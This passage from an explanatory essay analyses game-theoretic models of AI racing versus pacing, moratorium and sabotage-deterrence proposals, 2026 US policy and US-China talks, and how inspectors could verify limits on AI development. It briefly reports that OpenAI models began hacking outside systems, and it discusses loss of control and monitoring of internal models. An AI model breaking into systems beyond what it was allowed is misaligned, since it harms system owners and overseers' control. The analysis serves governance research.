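Now suppose one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 units behind. Under the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the follower develops at full speed while the leader keeps to the threshold, so the follower catches up after 0.2 time units. Slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader if both firms then pace, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing. Racing all along is worth 0.345. The leader gives up only its lead, as Amodei wants democracies to do, but whether it gains depends on what the follower does after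 catching up.

The firms can also wait too long to slow down. If they are level but already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they lose growth and remain in danger while they wait. With these numbers, they would accept a pause of up to 0.12 time units. If safety would take longer to catch up, both prefer to keep racing, although the danger is just as great.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at 0.6 of full speed instead of 0.5, the hazard boundaries would fall to 0.4 and 0.8. Racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9, because a firm would give up less growth by slowing down.

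But the threshold in this model keeps rising even if capability stands still. If safety researchers need more capable models to study, as Amodei thinks they did in 2023, a pause would close the gap more slowly than it does in the model. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits, and they would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

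### What happens when progress is secret

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately, but companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it, and let rivals see only released models. Each firm paces as long as everything it sees suggests that its rival is pacing too, and once that stops being true, the firm races forever.

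A firm that secretly races gains until its rival notices. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating would be worth 0.417 if the rival never noticed, compared with 0.40 from pacing, but only 0.345 if the rival noticed at once. If the rival notices after a delay of *L*, cheating is worth 0.417 − 0.072*e*^(−2.4*L*), which reaches 0.40 when *L* is about 0.61. The firms will therefore keep pacing only if they see each other's work within about 0.61 time units. After a delay of that length, the cheating firm is 0.3 units ahead, and it keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same speed.

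The longest delay that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger:

| Hazard rate | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The firms need to see each other's progress almost immediately if the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile, but they can tolerate secrecy if it is very large. With any delay in seeing that progress, racing together remains an equilibrium even when the hazard is above 1, so great danger makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one.

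The figure of 0.61 is in the model's time units, not months. For a firm that discounts future profits at 30% a year, one unit would be ten years, so the longest delay would be six years and the hazard 9% a year. The profits of two racing firms would then grow by only about 10% a year, which doesn't look much like today's AI industry. Fudenberg and Koh's more dependable conclusion is that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to evaluators who work inside the company.

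### Two countries and a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the philosopher Edward Roussel and six colleagues ask a similar question about governments. In their scenario, two countries each choose between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium that puts safety first. The country that reaches superintelligence first has a safe system if it chose the moratorium, but a 15% chance of losing control of the system if it raced. The researchers base that figure on surveys of AI experts.

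A contest function converts capability into a chance of winning. If both countries race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures how unpredictable the race is. A country that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in effective capability. If the two countries start out equal and σ is 0.1, this gain raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

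A safe victory is worth 1 to a country, and a safe victory by its rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control is worth −*C* to each country. The next table gives a country's average payoff if the winner takes everything (*W* = 1).

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
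| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is below about 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

A smaller prize lowers both boundaries. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, for example by sharing in new medicines, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the race also lowers them, because cutting precautions then does less to improve a country's chances of winning.

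A lead makes the leading country more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If the leader would win 73% of the time with both pausing, it joins a moratorium once *C* is above 0.4, but the follower joins only above 2.8. If the leader would win 95% of the time, the follower joins only above 3.9, since racing would raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large lead and then offer rivals a settlement, because a larger lead makes the follower harder to persuade unless the settlement also gives it a good share of the benefits.

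The model's assumption that a pause is enough to solve the safety problem favors a moratorium. A country that pauses can still win the race, and its system is then certain to be safe. The countries in the model also choose only once and cannot secretly break an agreement. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that without a way to verify an agreement, a moratorium could be impractical even if both countries wanted one.

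They argue that people expect greater harm from losing control of AI than they once did, and cite warnings by scientists, new government safety institutes and opinion polls. In one poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But in the model, only the government's belief matters, and a president may not share the public's fears.

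### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt suggested a different source of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to sabotage a state that is close to dominating the world through AI. A rival could begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally attack data centres physically. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommends ways to make it more stable, such as states saying in advance what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

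In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only punishment for cheating is a race that starts too late to remove the cheater's lead. Sabotage that destroyed that lead would deter cheating even if detection took longer.

For the threat to work, a state has to know when its rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Radar and satellites can detect nuclear missiles, but an AI breakthrough might be a better training method that a few researchers test on ordinary computers. If intelligence services wrongly detected such a breakthrough in 5% of years, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 40%, and a false alarm could start a war.

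It is also unclear whether states would carry out the threat. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons is extremely dangerous, and a government would have to take that risk based on a forecast. A cyberattack is less likely to start a war, but it might only delay the project by weeks. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy what researchers have learned, and copies of a model's weights may survive elsewhere.

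Deterrence could also make agreements harder to check. A government that fears sabotage has reason to spread its computing power over many sites, bury some of them and keep their locations secret. Its rivals would then see less of what it is doing and have more reason to fear the worst. States can reduce this problem by agreeing on inspections, but that means relying on cooperation as well as threats.

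### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have four layers of control:

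- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including the risk that it breaks into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but leaves open the option of making the measures law. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

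The board committee could be useful. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from auditors might have acted on such warnings.

The accord, however, is weak as an agreement to slow down. It doesn't limit speed or penalize a company that ignores it. The auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals learn nothing about one another's internal progress. That information sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies could share it at their regular meetings, if antitrust law allows.

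### What the law requires

The federal government has other ways to see new models early. In May 2026, several developers voluntarily agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. An executive order then set up a more formal review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and that the final order cut this to 30 after the industry and Sacks objected. A review before release doesn't cover the months when a company may already be using a model for its own research.

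Several states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits, but the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that they don't begin until 2028. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 12 times as long in January 2028 as it is now.

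A developer learns more about its rivals' accidents and promises through these laws than through the accord. The laws also apply to every large developer, so a company that obeys them gives up little of its lead over American competitors. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a state can't easily inspect a laboratory in China.

### Washington and Beijing

Both governments rejected a slowdown before their leaders met in September. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The same day, China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026)). Sam Altman had suggested that Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

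Officials were more willing to talk than their leaders' statements suggested. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI around the time of the summit. They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

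Trump nevertheless ruled out closer cooperation as the summit ended. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, and compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Three days later, hours before he signed the accord, he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

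In the moratorium model, a lead makes a country more willing to pause. Trump's refusal therefore fits the model only if he thinks the danger is small, as his talk of hoaxes suggests. He may also have a reason that the model leaves out. Letting a rival check an agreement can reveal how the leading country's systems work, and that country has more secrets to lose.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But they agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden,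 which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The military agreement was probably easier to reach because it slows neither side much. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Compliance with the agreement would also be hard to check, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer or a program chose a target.

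The incident channel could help more with an agreement to slow down, because it would give each government some early knowledge of the other's failures. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an incident that revealed how advanced its models were.

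### Restraint over cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that close rivals can sometimes hold back together. They said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public and didn't name the affected algorithms. They are keeping their methods secret and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

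The conditions were unusually favourable. Both companies had made the same kind of discovery, so neither gave up a lead by staying silent. Publishing the methods would have brought in little money and endangered systems that the companies and their customers use. The government was also closely involved. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography.

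Their statement announced no such pause. The companies agreed to limit what they publish, which is much easier than agreeing to limit what they develop. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If a third developer finds the same weaknesses, the first two companies' restraint will protect people only if the vulnerable algorithms have already been replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

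Still, the case fits the formal models fairly well. The danger was clear to both companies and threatened both, and each knew what the other had found. An agreement on the speed of AI research would have to create those conditions deliberately.

### What inspectors would have to check

A limit on AI development could apply to the chips a developer owns, its training runs or its models, and an outsider can check some of these far more easily than others.

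| | What inspectors could use | How well it works today |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, power use, satellite images | Fairly well for large data centres, poorly for smuggled or rented chips |
| Training runs | Records kept by the chips, checked by repeating parts of a run | Researchers have proposed methods, but no international agreement requires them |
| Internal models | Evaluators with an employee's access | Only at companies that invite them |

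Chips are the easiest thing to count, because a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. But chips can be smuggled, and a company can rent computing power abroad without owning any chips. Sales records will also become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that American rules allow them to buy, because they are trying to build their own supply.

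Chips could also help to prove where they are. A server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, provided nobody has tampered with the chip.

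Inspectors who know where a chip is may still not know what it is doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a sample of chips and repeat short parts of the training to check the developer's account of it. Even if a forbidden run used only 1% of a country's chips, checking 300 chips at random would find at least one of those used 95% of the time. However, inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and a government that planned to cheat would hide some.

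A limit on training runs would also weaken with time. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. After two years, a developer could obey the original limit and still train a model that would once have required eight times as much computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to stop capability from rising. Much of the progress now also comes from AI systems that write code and run experiments, and the chip activity this produces can look like ordinary service to customers.

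Internal models are therefore the most important and the hardest thing to check. A model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and outsiders can't see what it can do. The best available method is to put evaluators inside the company, as Amodei proposed. METR has already run a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. But METR depends on the companies for access, and they can limit what it publishes, as Anthropic did. An evaluator can reassure rivals only if the company can't control what the evaluator tells them.

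The evaluators could report a few agreed figures without revealing trade secrets, such as the most capable internal model's score on a shared test and the share of computing power used to build its successor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could try this now, because METR already works with some of them and all three face the same courts. The United States and China don't yet have an inspector that both trust.

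Governments have limited an arms agreement to what they could check before. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but testing continued underground for decades. An AI agreement that covered only large data centres might have a similar result, because developers would have more reason to seek progress that needs fewer chips.
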